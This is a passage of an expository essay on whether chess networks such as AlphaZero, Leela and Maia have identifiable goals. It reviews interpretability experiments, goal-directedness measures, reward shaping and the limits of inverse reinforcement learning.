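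AlphaZero resembles the maze agent because its features developed through training on game results. It would be more like Masha if someone retrained it on losing chess and it kept sorting positions by its king's safety.

### Leela's forgotten puzzles

Experiments on trained networks might reveal a rival goal more directly. Sandmann and colleagues examined a 15-layer Leela network playing without search. They fed each layer's activations into the policy head, with the contributions of all later layers set to zero, to see which move the network favoured at each stage. Playing strength rose with depth, from an Elo rating of 351 at the input to 1670 at the second-last layer and 2268 for the full network.

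The researchers then gave the network 10,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one clearly best line. The full network solved 88.6 per cent. The failures include what the researchers call forgotten puzzles, where an earlier layer contains the solution but the final output does not give it. The 8,648 puzzles described earlier are a larger set of forgotten puzzles, which the researchers compared with 23,601 solved ones. All of them are hard to judge without looking ahead. In the forgotten set, 76.9 per cent of the correct moves give check and 77.9 per cent are captures. In 68.3 per cent of the puzzles, the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two, like the smothered mate.

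The earlier layers apparently found these moves by working out at least part of the winning line, not by luck. When the researchers cut a single connection that carries information from the destination of the player's second move back to that of the first, the odds of the correct move fell by a factor of more than four in over 10 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. Probes could also identify the player's second move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still ahead until the last processing step before the policy head.

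To find out what displaced it, the researchers measured how the moves favoured by each layer would change a Stockfish concept c:

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

The sum runs over all legal moves m, and π(m) is the probability the layer gives to each. Early and middle layers tend to favor moves that threaten the opponent. Later layers increasingly favor moves that protect the engine's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

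The researchers then pushed the activations near the end of the network away from this focus on the opponent's threats. The network solved 519 more of the 10,000 puzzles and failed 129 that it had solved before. It solved 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved. These figures imply that roughly 450 of the 10,000 puzzles, or 4 to 5 per cent, were forgotten. The same change recovered 71.7 per cent of the larger set of forgotten puzzles.

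A bias towards safety therefore seems to cause many of the failures. With the change, the network also solved puzzles that it had not previously solved at any layer, so the change probably made it more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles built around sacrifices.

It is less clear that the bias is a goal. If Leela valued safety for its own sake, we would expect its value head to rate safe positions higher, but in the forgotten puzzles it nearly always favours the correct move. In Leela's training search on these puzzles, the correct move received 93.1 per cent of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. The last layer, where the network loses many of the solutions, also adds about 600 Elo points to its strength. The bias looks like a habit of caution that helps in most positions and fails in unusual ones.

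However, the policy head can play without search, and then nothing corrects the habit. An observer would sometimes see it choose a safe move over a forced checkmate, and could reasonably describe it as caring about safety. Sandmann and colleagues show that the training objective would have favoured the solution in these positions, but a network can learn to favour something else.

### When the value head contradicts the policy head

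In Leela's forgotten puzzles, the value head is usually right and the policy head wrong. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues found many cases of the reverse. They trained small AlphaZero-style networks on tic-tac-toe, four-by-four tic-tac-toe, and Connect Four, all games in which a computer can work out the correct result.

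Grupen and colleagues checked every legal position in ordinary tic-tac-toe. With search, the system played perfectly, yet its value head made serious mistakes, including a cluster of squared errors above 3.5. In a won position, an error that large means an estimate below −0.87, which is a confident prediction of a loss. In many cases the policy head chose the winning move anyway. They attribute this contradiction to the training formula, which has a separate term for each head but none for agreement between them. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a longer account of the same tests, reports that the policy head also played suboptimally when the researchers switched off the search, which had been masking the weaknesses of both heads.

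To find positions that the network evaluated badly in the two larger games, the researchers made the system play the move its own search rated lowest. In 100,000 games, they found 10,241 endgame positions on the four-by-four board and 52,768 in Connect Four with a squared error above 1. The average errors were 2.63 and 2.36, but these do not describe the network's usual accuracy because the researchers selected the positions for their large errors.

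They also measured the overall disagreement between the heads. For this they turned the value estimates into move probabilities,

π_v(a) = e^v(a) / Σ e^v(b)

where v(a) is the estimate after move a and the sum runs over all legal moves b. They then calculated how far these probabilities diverge from the system's usual ones, with 0 meaning that they are identical. The measure has a weakness. Estimates lie between −1 and +1, so a winning move can get at most e², or about 7.4, times the probability of a losing one. Suppose a player has one winning move and six losing ones, and the estimates are perfect. The formula gives the winning move only 55 per cent, and a policy that always plays it gets a disagreement score of 0.59, although the two heads agree completely. The average for the selected Connect Four positions was 0.975, so the formula may account for part of it. A version that the researchers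 trained from random starting positions made almost no large errors but still had a high disagreement score, which fits this explanation. The weakness does not affect the cases where the policy head picks a winning move and the value head predicts a loss.

Those cases look like plain errors. They were most serious in positions that the system had rarely or never seen in training, which suggests a lack of data. A rival goal should also bias the errors in a consistent direction, for instance by raising the estimate whenever a player controls the centre, and Grupen and colleagues report no such pattern. Leela's caution does have a consistent direction, but it appears in the policy head, where the search usually corrects it. To show that an engine pursues a rival goal, researchers would need to find a consistent bias in the estimates that its search follows.

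### How far training corrects the estimates

Training works against such a bias. Suppose again that the value head overrates attacks by 0.1. The search then leads the engine into many of these attacks, and they turn out worse than predicted. The average slope of the squared error is

2(v − E[z | s]) = 0.2

so gradient descent lowers the estimate, and continues until the slope reaches zero. In positions that the engine meets often, the value head will therefore tend to lose any bias that makes its forecasts worse.

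Hubinger and colleagues make a related point about systems that combine a hand-written search with a component trained to predict reward. Training selects that component for accurate predictions, even where inaccurate predictions would have led to good play. This describes the value head well, whereas a network scored only on its moves could keep inaccurate evaluations that happened to win games.

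However, training tends to correct overrated positions sooner than underrated ones. The search heads for positions the network overrates, so those errors soon show up in the results. It avoids positions the network underrates, so those errors may last much longer. The random choice of moves in training and the random noise that Leela's training adds to the policy head's probabilities for the current position bring some of these neglected positions into the games, but cannot bring in all of them.

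Hubinger and colleagues also note that the training data don't fully determine how a model of the training objective applies outside that data. Two value heads could give the same estimates for every position from ordinary games but different ones when each side starts with nine queens. Once training has ended, a poor result no longer changes the estimate. In 2022, Wang and colleagues beat a professional-level Go program of AlphaZero's type with simple tricks that amateurs can easily counter, and Grupen and colleagues suspect that inconsistent value estimates cause failures of this kind. The program presumably chose its moves in those games by its own evaluation, but a program that aimed only to win and forecast badly would have lost the same games.

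## The case that no ultimate goal can be read off a network

The first two views both hold that the engine has a goal but differ on what it is. Some people reject the assumption that it has one. In one version of their view, a value network is a predictor and wants nothing, so asking what it values is a category mistake. A weather forecaster can give a 90 per cent chance of rain without wanting rain, and the value head is likewise trained to predict results accurately, not to win.

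If someone changed a sign in AlphaZero's search so that it followed the moves with the worst estimates for the player making them, the engine would steer towards lost positions. Its forecasts would become less accurate, since the network learned from games in which both sides tried to win. But the network's weights would be unchanged, so a probe for material would have the same r² on the same positions. The probe's result therefore cannot show whether the engine is trying to win or to lose.

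This argument works well against claims about the value head alone, but the whole engine selects moves. The policy head learns to predict the search's output, yet Leela can also play without search by making the move this head rates highest. Whether an output is a forecast or a choice therefore depends partly on how the surrounding program uses it. Training a network to predict also doesn't rule out a learned objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

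### Goals as useful descriptions

In the other version of the view, goals are descriptions that an observer finds useful. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system when this helps predict its behaviour. He called this the intentional stance. A person can usefully describe a thermostat as trying to keep a room warm without finding anything inside it that resembles a wish.

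Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system has goals depends on choices the observer makes. One choice is what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, since even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be described as wanting the room at 20 degrees. Another is where to draw the system's boundary. In a learning program with a neural network, the boundary could include every layer or only the last few. By this reasoning, the predictor objection follows from drawing the boundary around AlphaZero's value head, and a boundary that includes the search gives a different answer.

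### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts moves

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Given a utility function U, which scores outcomes, a system is goal-directed towards U to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising U" predicts its behaviour.

The hypothesis has to allow for clumsy agents as well as skilled ones. For a single decision in a situation s, it therefore gives each action a the probability

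π_β(a | s) = e^(β·U(a, s)) / Σ e^(β·U(b, s))

where U(a, s) is the expected utility of the action and the sum runs over all available actions b. If β is zero, all n actions are equally likely. As β grows, the best action takes nearly all the probability. MEG uses whichever β predicts best and compares the result with random guessing:

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n)]

The average is over the situations the system meets and the actions it takes. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. If getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

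The same calculation can compare the hypotheses "wins games" and "keeps material". Suppose an engine faces positions with two moves each, only one of which wins, and it always plays the winning move. The first hypothesis gives +1 to the winning move and −1 to the other. The second gives +1 to the move that keeps more material and −1 to the other. In ordinary positions the winning move also keeps more material, but in positions like the smothered mate it loses material.

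| Share of positions that require a sacrifice | MEG for "wins games" | MEG for "keeps material" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Half | 0.69 | 0 |
| All | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Without sacrifices the two hypotheses are equally good, and a few sacrifices barely separate them. In the last row, "keeps material" gets the maximum score for an engine that reliably gives material away, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention this property and suggest correcting it by making the score negative when the system does worse on U than random behaviour would. The last score then becomes −0.69.

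"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also proves a theorem about instrumental goals. If an agent's decisions affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. In chess, a move affects the result only through the position it leads to. An engine that appears to aim at winning will therefore appear to aim at least as strongly at reaching particular positions, and MEG cannot show which is its ultimate goal. The theorem does not extend to the material count, because a move can also affect the result through where the pieces stand, as the queen sacrifice does.

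### Winning, or winning by a margin

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) criticises both this measure and attempts to find goals inside networks. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a system fits the formal model an observer has chosen for it.

One argument concerns the granularity of goals. A tennis player might want to win a match, to win it by a certain margin, or to win it in under a certain number of minutes. Anyone can make a goal more specific by adding a condition, and the same behaviour will often fit both versions.

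MEG tends to give the longer version a higher score. Suppose a chess position has 40 legal moves, 10 of them winning, and the engine always plays the winning move that gains the most material. "Wins games" predicts each of the ten winning moves with equal probability and scores ln 40 − ln 10, or 1.39. "Wins with the most material" predicts the exact move and scores ln 40, or 3.69. But the engine might be indifferent between the ten moves and pick the same one each time.

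MacDermott and colleagues found a similar effect in a small grid world. As they enlarged the goal region, the score for the true reward fell, because more ways of behaving earned a high reward. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its route better than the true reward did.

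Rajcic and Søgaard add that an agent's behaviour may contain no evidence of whether it has a particular goal. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse that wants cheese and one that doesn't will be equally unsuccessful. Similarly, a chess game is a draw once only the two kings remain, so nothing the engine does then could show whether it wants to win. They also object that the formalism behind MEG treats everything outside a single agent as random, although real agents respond to one another. For a chess engine, researchers could fix the opponent's way of playing and treat it as part of the environment, but the MEG score would then depend on which opponent they chose.

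### Recovering a task from the weights

Another objection is that two systems may pursue the same goal with entirely different internals, so a probe trained on one might find nothing in the other. To demonstrate this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks that involved separating two clouds of points. They then tried to predict which task each network had learned from its raw weights. With enough networks for a reliable result, neither a linear nor a non-linear classifier did better than chance.

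They infer that networks do not encode goals directly, although they accept that the classifier's own limitations might explain the failure. Such limitations are likely. As *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) explains, reordering the neurons in a hidden layer changes the list of weights without changing what the network computes. A layer of only ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings. Linear networks with a hidden layer have even more freedom. If A and B are the weight matrices of two successive layers, the network computes BAx from an input x, and for any invertible matrix M,

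(BM⁻¹)(MA) = BA

so infinitely many sets of weights do exactly the same thing. A classifier that looks at the raw numbers may miss this, while one that first multiplies the two matrices together would see the network's whole function (apart from any constants). Some methods avoid the problem by passing inputs through a network and comparing its responses, an approach that *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) describes. If the two tasks need different dividing lines, a few well-chosen test points would be enough to tell these networks apart.

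Other researchers have recovered tasks from raw weights. Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, used small recurrent networks, each trained to imitate one of five simple machines. Given 1,000 example networks for each machine, two of his classifiers identified the machine with 100 per cent accuracy. When there were 100 more complicated machines to choose from, the best classifier was right 46 per cent of the time and the worst 3 per cent, where guessing would give 1 per cent. Kurtenbach and Shamir (2025), in *An open dataset of neural networks for hypernetwork research*, trained 10,000 image classifiers, each to recognise one of ten kinds of object, such as churches or parachutes. A simple statistical method identified the object from the weights with 72 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

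The failure on two artificial tasks therefore doesn't generalise even to other small networks. But the successes aren't evidence for goals either, because they recover what a network learned to do, which we already know for AlphaZero.

McGrath and colleagues trained their probes on activations within a single network, where the neurons keep the same order from one chess position to the next. Such a probe doesn't have to work on another network that arranges the same information differently, because researchers can train a new probe for that network. The argument from multiple realization therefore counts against a universal goal detector, but much less against finding out what one particular network represents.

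### Reading sub-goals from activations

Unlike Dennett, Jerry Fodor argued that having a goal requires an internal representation of it. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for such representations in a 32-billion-parameter language model. They asked the model to write programs that carry out several steps in order, such as checking a list of words for palindromes and then counting something else.

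Researchers found 122 attention heads, components that bring together information from different parts of a text, whose combined output encodes the next step. Three tokens (words or parts of words) before the model began to write a step, they could turn this output into a correct plain English description more than 90 per cent of the time. When they copied the output from a Python program into an unfinished C++ program, the model carried out the same step in up to 96 per cent of cases, using different code.

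This is good evidence that a large network can represent what it is about to do separately from how it will do it. There was some redundancy, since the model could usually complete the step even when the researchers prevented the 122 heads from reading the instructions. Its performance fell sharply only when they did the same to 250 heads. More importantly, the instructions had listed the steps, and each step was a means to completing a program someone had requested, so the experiment does not bear on whether the model had an ultimate goal. A similar experiment on a chess network might find a representation of "attack the king next", which would be consistent with all three views.

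*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable result for a language model that had to move to a marked square on a grid. Probes recovered the square's approximate position from the model's activations, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that position. But here too the researchers had told the model where to go.

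Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness in general. They fine-tuned versions of a language model on maths problems, scoring either one random token per text (sparse) or every token (dense), and trained a classifier to distinguish the two from the models' activations. It could still distinguish them in models fine-tuned on a different set of problems. They use sparse scoring as a stand-in for rewards that only a far-sighted agent would obtain, and call the evidence preliminary. AlphaZero's reward comes only at the end of a game, which is as sparse as a game allows. Even if such a classifier labelled AlphaZero goal-directed, it would not show whether the goal was to win, to lose or to promote pawns.

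### Ngo's objection to terminal goals

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who mentored Xu and Rivera's project, separately objects that the division between instrumental and terminal goals is itself confused. He compares it to dividing genes into instrumental ones, which help an organism reproduce, and terminal ones, which are passed on for their own sake. The genes for chlorophyll hardly ever change, so one could call them terminal and predict that a plant's other genes will evolve in ways that help pass them on. This prediction would be correct, but no gene is really terminal in evolutionary terms. The chlorophyll genes are difficult to replace because they evolved early and many later genes came to depend on them.

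Ngo suggests that human values develop similarly. People start with early values and find strategies for achieving them. These strategies become values themselves and lead to further strategies. One can describe which goals have power over which others, and which are easiest to replace, without dividing them into two kinds.

Material gained weight in AlphaZero's value estimates before king safety did, and features that developed later may depend on it. If so, removing the concept of material could badly damage the network even if material was never a goal in itself. A concept's early appearance and central place in a network are therefore poor evidence that it is a terminal goal.

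However, the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals is still useful, because instrumental goals depend on beliefs in a way that terminal goals do not. Someone who eats spinach only for its health benefits has no reason to continue after learning that it is unhealthy, but someone who likes the taste still does. Strategies also don't always become values. For example, many people work for years at jobs they never come to love.

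AlphaZero's training has a clearer structure than human development. If different results counted as wins, further training would change what the value head had learned about material, but nothing it learned about material could change the rules. This dependence ends when training stops and the weights are fixed, so Ngo's description of hardened strategies may fit the finished network better than the process that produced it.

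### When two descriptions predict different moves

Two goal descriptions that predict the same move in every possible position differ only in words. For example, doubling all the utilities expresses the same goal in different units and leaves MEG unchanged. But the descriptions people argue about usually agree only on the positions an engine normally encounters. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that different attributions of beliefs may give identical predictions in the situations people care about, and that there may be no ground truth about which is correct. A realist about goals can reply that if the attributions make different predictions in other situations, at least one will be wrong about what the system does there.

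An engine that cares only about winning may play differently from one that also cares about the margin. If checkmate is just as certain a move later, the second engine has a reason to capture an undefended rook first, and the first does not. In the variant that allows players to capture their own pieces, AlphaZero needlessly captured its own queen, which is strong evidence against a strong preference for a large margin. Obtaining this evidence didn't require defining what it means for an engine to "want" something.

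Tests of an engine's moves never rule out every alternative goal. Someone can always propose that the engine aims to win except in some untested position. A realist about goals then has to appeal to something besides the moves, such as the simplicity of a description or what is known about how the engine was built.

Knowing how an engine works can also help predict where a description such as "it tries to win" will fail. For AlphaZero, the description fails where the value head's estimates are poor. But those estimates may be erratic far from the training positions, and "it pursues high estimates" then predicts very little until someone runs the network.

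Rajcic and Søgaard would accept some of this. They are open to using measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, and they recommend observing agents in realistic simulations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing an agent's circumstances might separate its true goals from those that merely fit its usual behaviour. Both proposals involve observing behaviour, and a simulation could include unfamiliar situations. If one description kept yielding correct predictions in all of them, a realist and Rajcic and Søgaard would expect the same next move, though the realist would call the description the engine's goal and Rajcic and Søgaard would call it a model that fits.

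## Why choices and value estimates leave the objective open

Two agents can play the same move in every possible position and still receive different rewards. For example, a designer can add or remove a reward for material without changing any of an agent's best moves.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this is possible. They studied shaping, which means giving a learning program extra rewards for progress, because a program rewarded only at the end of a long task may learn slowly. Badly chosen extra rewards can backfire. Klassen (2016), in slides on the theorem also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a program learned to ride a bicycle to a goal. It received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles with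 a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The remedy is to charge the agent for going back as much as it earned for going forward. Choose any function Φ that gives each position a number, called its potential, and for every move from a position s to a position s′ add the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, a trip that ends where it began now earns nothing extra. Ng and colleagues proved that any policy (a rule for choosing moves) that is optimal under the original rewards is also optimal with F included, and vice versa.

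Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the rewards over a whole game. If the game passes through positions s₀ to s_N, and its original return is G, the new return is

G′ = G + γᴺ·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the intermediate positions cancel, because the agent gains each one on arrival and loses it on departure. The potential of the starting position is the same whatever the agent does. But the agent's moves help decide where the game ends, so the potential of the final position can affect its choices. In an example from Grześ, one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent gets 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. The theorem therefore requires every final position to have a potential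 of zero.

The theorem is about a single agent in an environment, so applying it to chess means holding the opponent's strategy fixed. Grześ reports that two groups independently extended it to several agents learning at once. They showed that potential-based shaping preserves the game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

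### A queen sacrifice with a bonus for material

Suppose material is level, rewards are undiscounted, and an agent has two plans against a fixed opponent. It can give up its queen for nothing and then checkmate, or win a pawn and then draw. Let Φ be 0.2 times the material balance in unfinished positions and zero in final ones.

| | Sacrifice the queen and mate | Win a pawn and draw |
|---|---|---|
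| Reward for the change in material | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| Reward for the result | +1 | 0 |
| Repayment when the game ends | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| Total | 1 | 0 |
| Total without the repayment | −0.8 | 0.2 |

An agent rewarded only for the result also gets 1 for the win and 0 for the draw, so both agents sacrifice the queen. Without the repayment, the material on the board at the end counts towards the total, and the agent rewarded for material takes the pawn and the draw instead.

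The two agents that sacrifice the queen value the next position differently. Once the queen is gone, the agent rewarded only for the result expects a further 1. The shaped agent expects 2.8, because it will also get back the 1.8 that it lost. Klassen's slides state the general rule:

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

where V is the value under the original rewards and V′ the value with shaping. In the same way, after winning a pawn and heading for a draw, the shaped agent values its position at −0.2, compared with 0 for the other agent.

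This can mislead a researcher who looks for material in a value estimate. Suppose an extra pawn improves the expected result by 0.2 in roughly level positions. A regression like the one McGrath and colleagues ran on AlphaZero would then give pawns a weight of 0.2 in the agent that isn't rewarded for material, and 0.2 − 0.2, or zero, in the shaped agent, which is. Someone who took the weight as a measure of how much an agent cares about material would be wrong about both agents. Klassen mentions the extreme case where Φ equals V. The shaped agent's value is then zero in every position, and the agent can find its best moves from the next reward alone.

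If a researcher knows which quantity is the value, the two agents are easy to tell apart. Without discounting or chance, the value of a position equals the reward for the best move plus the value of the position that follows, so

reward = V(before) − V(after)

For the queen sacrifice this gives 1 − 1 = 0 in one agent and 1 − 2.8 = −1.8 in the other.

But a network may compute several quantities that look like values. One example is compensation, the chess term for the advantages a player has in return for lost material. An agent rewarded only for the result might estimate compensation as its forecast of the result minus 0.2 per pawn of material. After the queen sacrifice, that estimate would be 1 − (−1.8), or 2.8. A researcher who mistook it for the value would conclude that the agent counts losing a queen as a gain of 1.8, when its reward for material is zero.

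DeepMind trained AlphaZero's value head to predict the game's result, z. We know what it estimates because that training is documented, and we could not have worked this out from AlphaZero's moves.

Watching an agent learn might not help either. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners that keep a table of Q-values, their estimates of the future reward from each action. One receives shaping rewards, while the other receives none but starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that if both have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts throughout learning. They also choose each next action with the same probabilities, as long as those probabilities depend only on the differences between Q-values. So an agent rewarded for gaining material can be indistinguishable from one that started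 out expecting more from positions with extra material. The proof is for Q-learning and extends to several related methods, but AlphaZero learns differently.

Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, potential-based rewards are the only added rewards guaranteed not to change the best policy. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, adds that this half of the result relies on an assumption, which later work weakened, about how the environment can change from one state to the next. In a particular game, many other rewards may also leave the best policy unchanged.

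For example, suppose an agent gets a bonus of 0.001 for each pawn's worth of material it is ahead in the final position. The largest possible lead is 103 pawns, with nine queens and all the other original pieces against a bare king, so the bonuses in two games can differ by at most 0.206. A win is worth a full point more than a draw. Against an opponent that always replies the same way, this agent will therefore never accept a worse result for more material. It uses material only to choose between games with equal results, so its play is also optimal for an agent rewarded only for the result.

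### Inferring a reward from moves

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the complete set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writes out their condition for rewards that depend only on the current state. For every state s and every available action a,

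Σ P(s′ | s, π(s))·V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′)

Here π(s) is the action the agent takes, P gives the probability of each next state s′, and V is the value of continuing to behave as observed. In chess, the position after the agent's move must on average be worth at least as much as the position after any other move.

A reward of zero everywhere passes this test because both sides of the inequality are then zero. An agent with no preferences could play any move, including a world champion's. If two reward functions satisfy the inequality, so does any positively weighted sum of them, because V is a sum of expected rewards. So if an engine never has to sacrifice material, and rewards for winning and for material both explain its moves, every such mixture of the two explains them equally well.

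Observing a sound queen sacrifice would rule out the reward for material alone, but many of the mixtures would remain possible. With U = z + 0.01m, giving up nine pawns' worth of material lowers U by 0.09, while turning a draw into a win raises it by 1.

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) catalogues which changes to a reward leave different kinds of data unchanged, and which changes different applications can tolerate. Shaping leaves the best play the same, so someone who wants to infer a reward and use it to train another strong chess player doesn't need to know whether the original was shaped. They would need to know if they were trying to find out whether the original engine received a reward for capturing pieces.

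More varied behaviour can narrow the range of possible objectives. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts planning, which finds a policy from an environment and a goal, with inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the goal from the environment and the policy. According to the paper, a reward can be fully determined only with optimal behaviour from several environments. For example, an agent that prefers winning positions and one that prefers positions with more pieces may agree under ordinary rules but disagree when the rules make extra pieces a disadvantage.

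That can work for rewards attached to positions, but a shaping reward depends on the change between positions. The theorem of Ng and colleagues holds in every environment, so as long as final positions have a potential of zero, changing the rules will never make the shaped and unshaped agents play differently if both play optimally under the new rules.

### Beliefs and utilities

Even when we know that a number is an agent's value estimate, it combines two things. One is what the agent believes will happen, and the other is how much it values each possible outcome. In a game with several possible outcomes o, the estimate is

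V = Σ P(o)·U(o)

where P(o) is the probability the agent gives to an outcome and U(o) is the outcome's utility.

Suppose an engine rates a position at +0.6. If a win is worth 1 and a draw 0, it may expect to win 60 per cent of the time and draw the rest. Or it may be certain of a draw by repetition in which it keeps an extra rook, and value that draw at 0.6. It would do so if its utility were z + 0.12m, where z is the result of the game and m is its material lead in pawns, because a rook counts as five pawns. The estimate is the same in both cases, but only in the second does the engine value material for its own sake.

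Playing out many games from such positions would help. If the engine wins about 60 per cent and draws the rest, the estimate works as a forecast of the result. If every game is a draw, either the engine forecasts badly or it forecast the draw correctly and also values keeping its rook. We can't tell which from the results. It helps if a network reports the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately, as Leela's does.

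Moves leave a similar ambiguity. Imagine an engine that doesn't know whether its opponent is careless or careful. Let a be the result of a move against a careless opponent and b its result against a careful one. An engine that thinks both are equally likely, and cares equally about every game, rates the move at

0.5a + 0.5b

Another engine thinks the opponent is careless with a probability of 75 per cent, but cares three times as much about results against careful opponents. It rates the move at

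0.75a + 0.25·3b = 0.75a + 0.75b

This is exactly one and a half times the first engine's rating for every move. The two engines therefore always choose the same move, even though they use different assumptions about the opponent and have different objectives.

Some theorems recover a single set of beliefs and a single utility function from an agent's preferences. The best known, by the statistician Leonard Savage, avoids the problem above partly by assuming that a given outcome is worth the same in all circumstances, which excludes the second engine. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem also requires the agent's complete ranking of its options, whereas a policy reveals only the option the agent most prefers. They add that it may be possible to fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random, which would not mean the agent had learned anything about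 the world.

Richens and colleagues prove that if the goal is known, behaviour can reveal what an agent's policy implies about its environment. Their method applies to agents that accept goals as instructions. A researcher offers the agent two incompatible goals and observes which one it attempts. A competent agent attempts the goal that is more likely to succeed, so enough choices reveal how likely each action is to lead to each result. In tests on a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the average error in these estimates shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent could handle well. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals. If an agent can pursue only immediate outcomes, its choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

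AlphaZero does not take goals as instructions, but its training formula fixes the utilities of winning, drawing and losing, so a +0.6 from its value head is a forecast of the game's result. Someone who found the same network with no record of its training could not rule out, from that number alone, that its objective included keeping rooks.

### Networks trained to imitate people

Networks that learn to predict human moves contain a lot of chess knowledge, as do networks trained to win. Finding concepts such as material and threats in a network is therefore not good evidence that it was trained to win.

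Maia is a family of chess networks built to play like people rather than as well as possible. The latest version, Maia-3, takes a player's Elo rating as an input and outputs the probability that a person with that rating would play each move. It chooses its moves directly from these probabilities, without search. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studies what happens inside the network as the rating input rises from 700 to 2500 while the weights stay fixed.

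Litman collected positions in which a player can fork the enemy king and queen, attacking both at once to win the queen. He switched off each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and measured the effect on the forking move. For knight forks, two heads in the deeper layers contributed four to eight times as much at a rating of 2500 as at 700, and together accounted for 30 per cent of the total effect at the higher rating. One of them seems to link a valuable piece's square to the squares from which a knight could attack both it and another piece. This interpretation is tentative because it is based on the head's attention pattern in a single position.

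Maia-3 can also use the same weights to play badly. In the fork positions, Litman tracked the network's most probable move that left a piece to be captured for nothing. As the rating input rose from 700 to 2500, the probability of these blunders fell by about a third for bishops and by more than half for pawns, knights and rooks. The network gives blunders a higher probability at low ratings because weaker players make them more often. Its training rewards accurate predictions of blunders and brilliant moves alike.

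Litman did not look for material or king safety. Maia-3 also estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss, so some of its knowledge may come from predicting results. Chess-GPT, a language model trained only on the written moves of chess games, is a clearer case. According to Litman's summary of work by Adam Karvonen (2024), it nevertheless represents the board and uses that representation in its computations.

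Unsurprisingly, imitation produces such knowledge. People usually capture an undefended queen, so a network predicts their moves better if it represents where the queens are and what defends them. The people in the training games were mostly trying to win, so winning indirectly explains what the network learned. But a probe that finds chess knowledge cannot show whether the network was trained to win games itself or to predict players who were trying to win.

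The concepts could still differ in detail. A network that imitates weak players might give material more weight than one trained on results, because weak players overvalue it. To use such a difference as evidence, a researcher would need to compare networks whose training is already known, and the evidence would be how much weight a network gives a concept rather than whether the concept is present.

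### What a wrong reading costs

Van Roy (2025) notes in *Reward Learning* that rewards are easy to assign in chess. Outside games, people often have to infer the reward, and they may mistake something useful for something valuable in itself.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses the confusion of value with reward in AI systems that learn human goals as their reward. It does not study the goals that researchers might find inside a network. In its opening example, an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and wants to be healthy. A system that gets this wrong makes the same mistake as someone who concludes that material is a chess engine's goal because the engine uses it.

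Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with the value V* if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

for some positive number c, some constant k and some β above 0 and up to 1. The numbers c and k only change the scale and the zero point. β is the degree of conflation. A β close to 0 means that the proxy is almost the true reward, and a β of 1 means that it treats value as reward entirely. V* here is measured relative to the average reward under the best policy, because their example has no final state.

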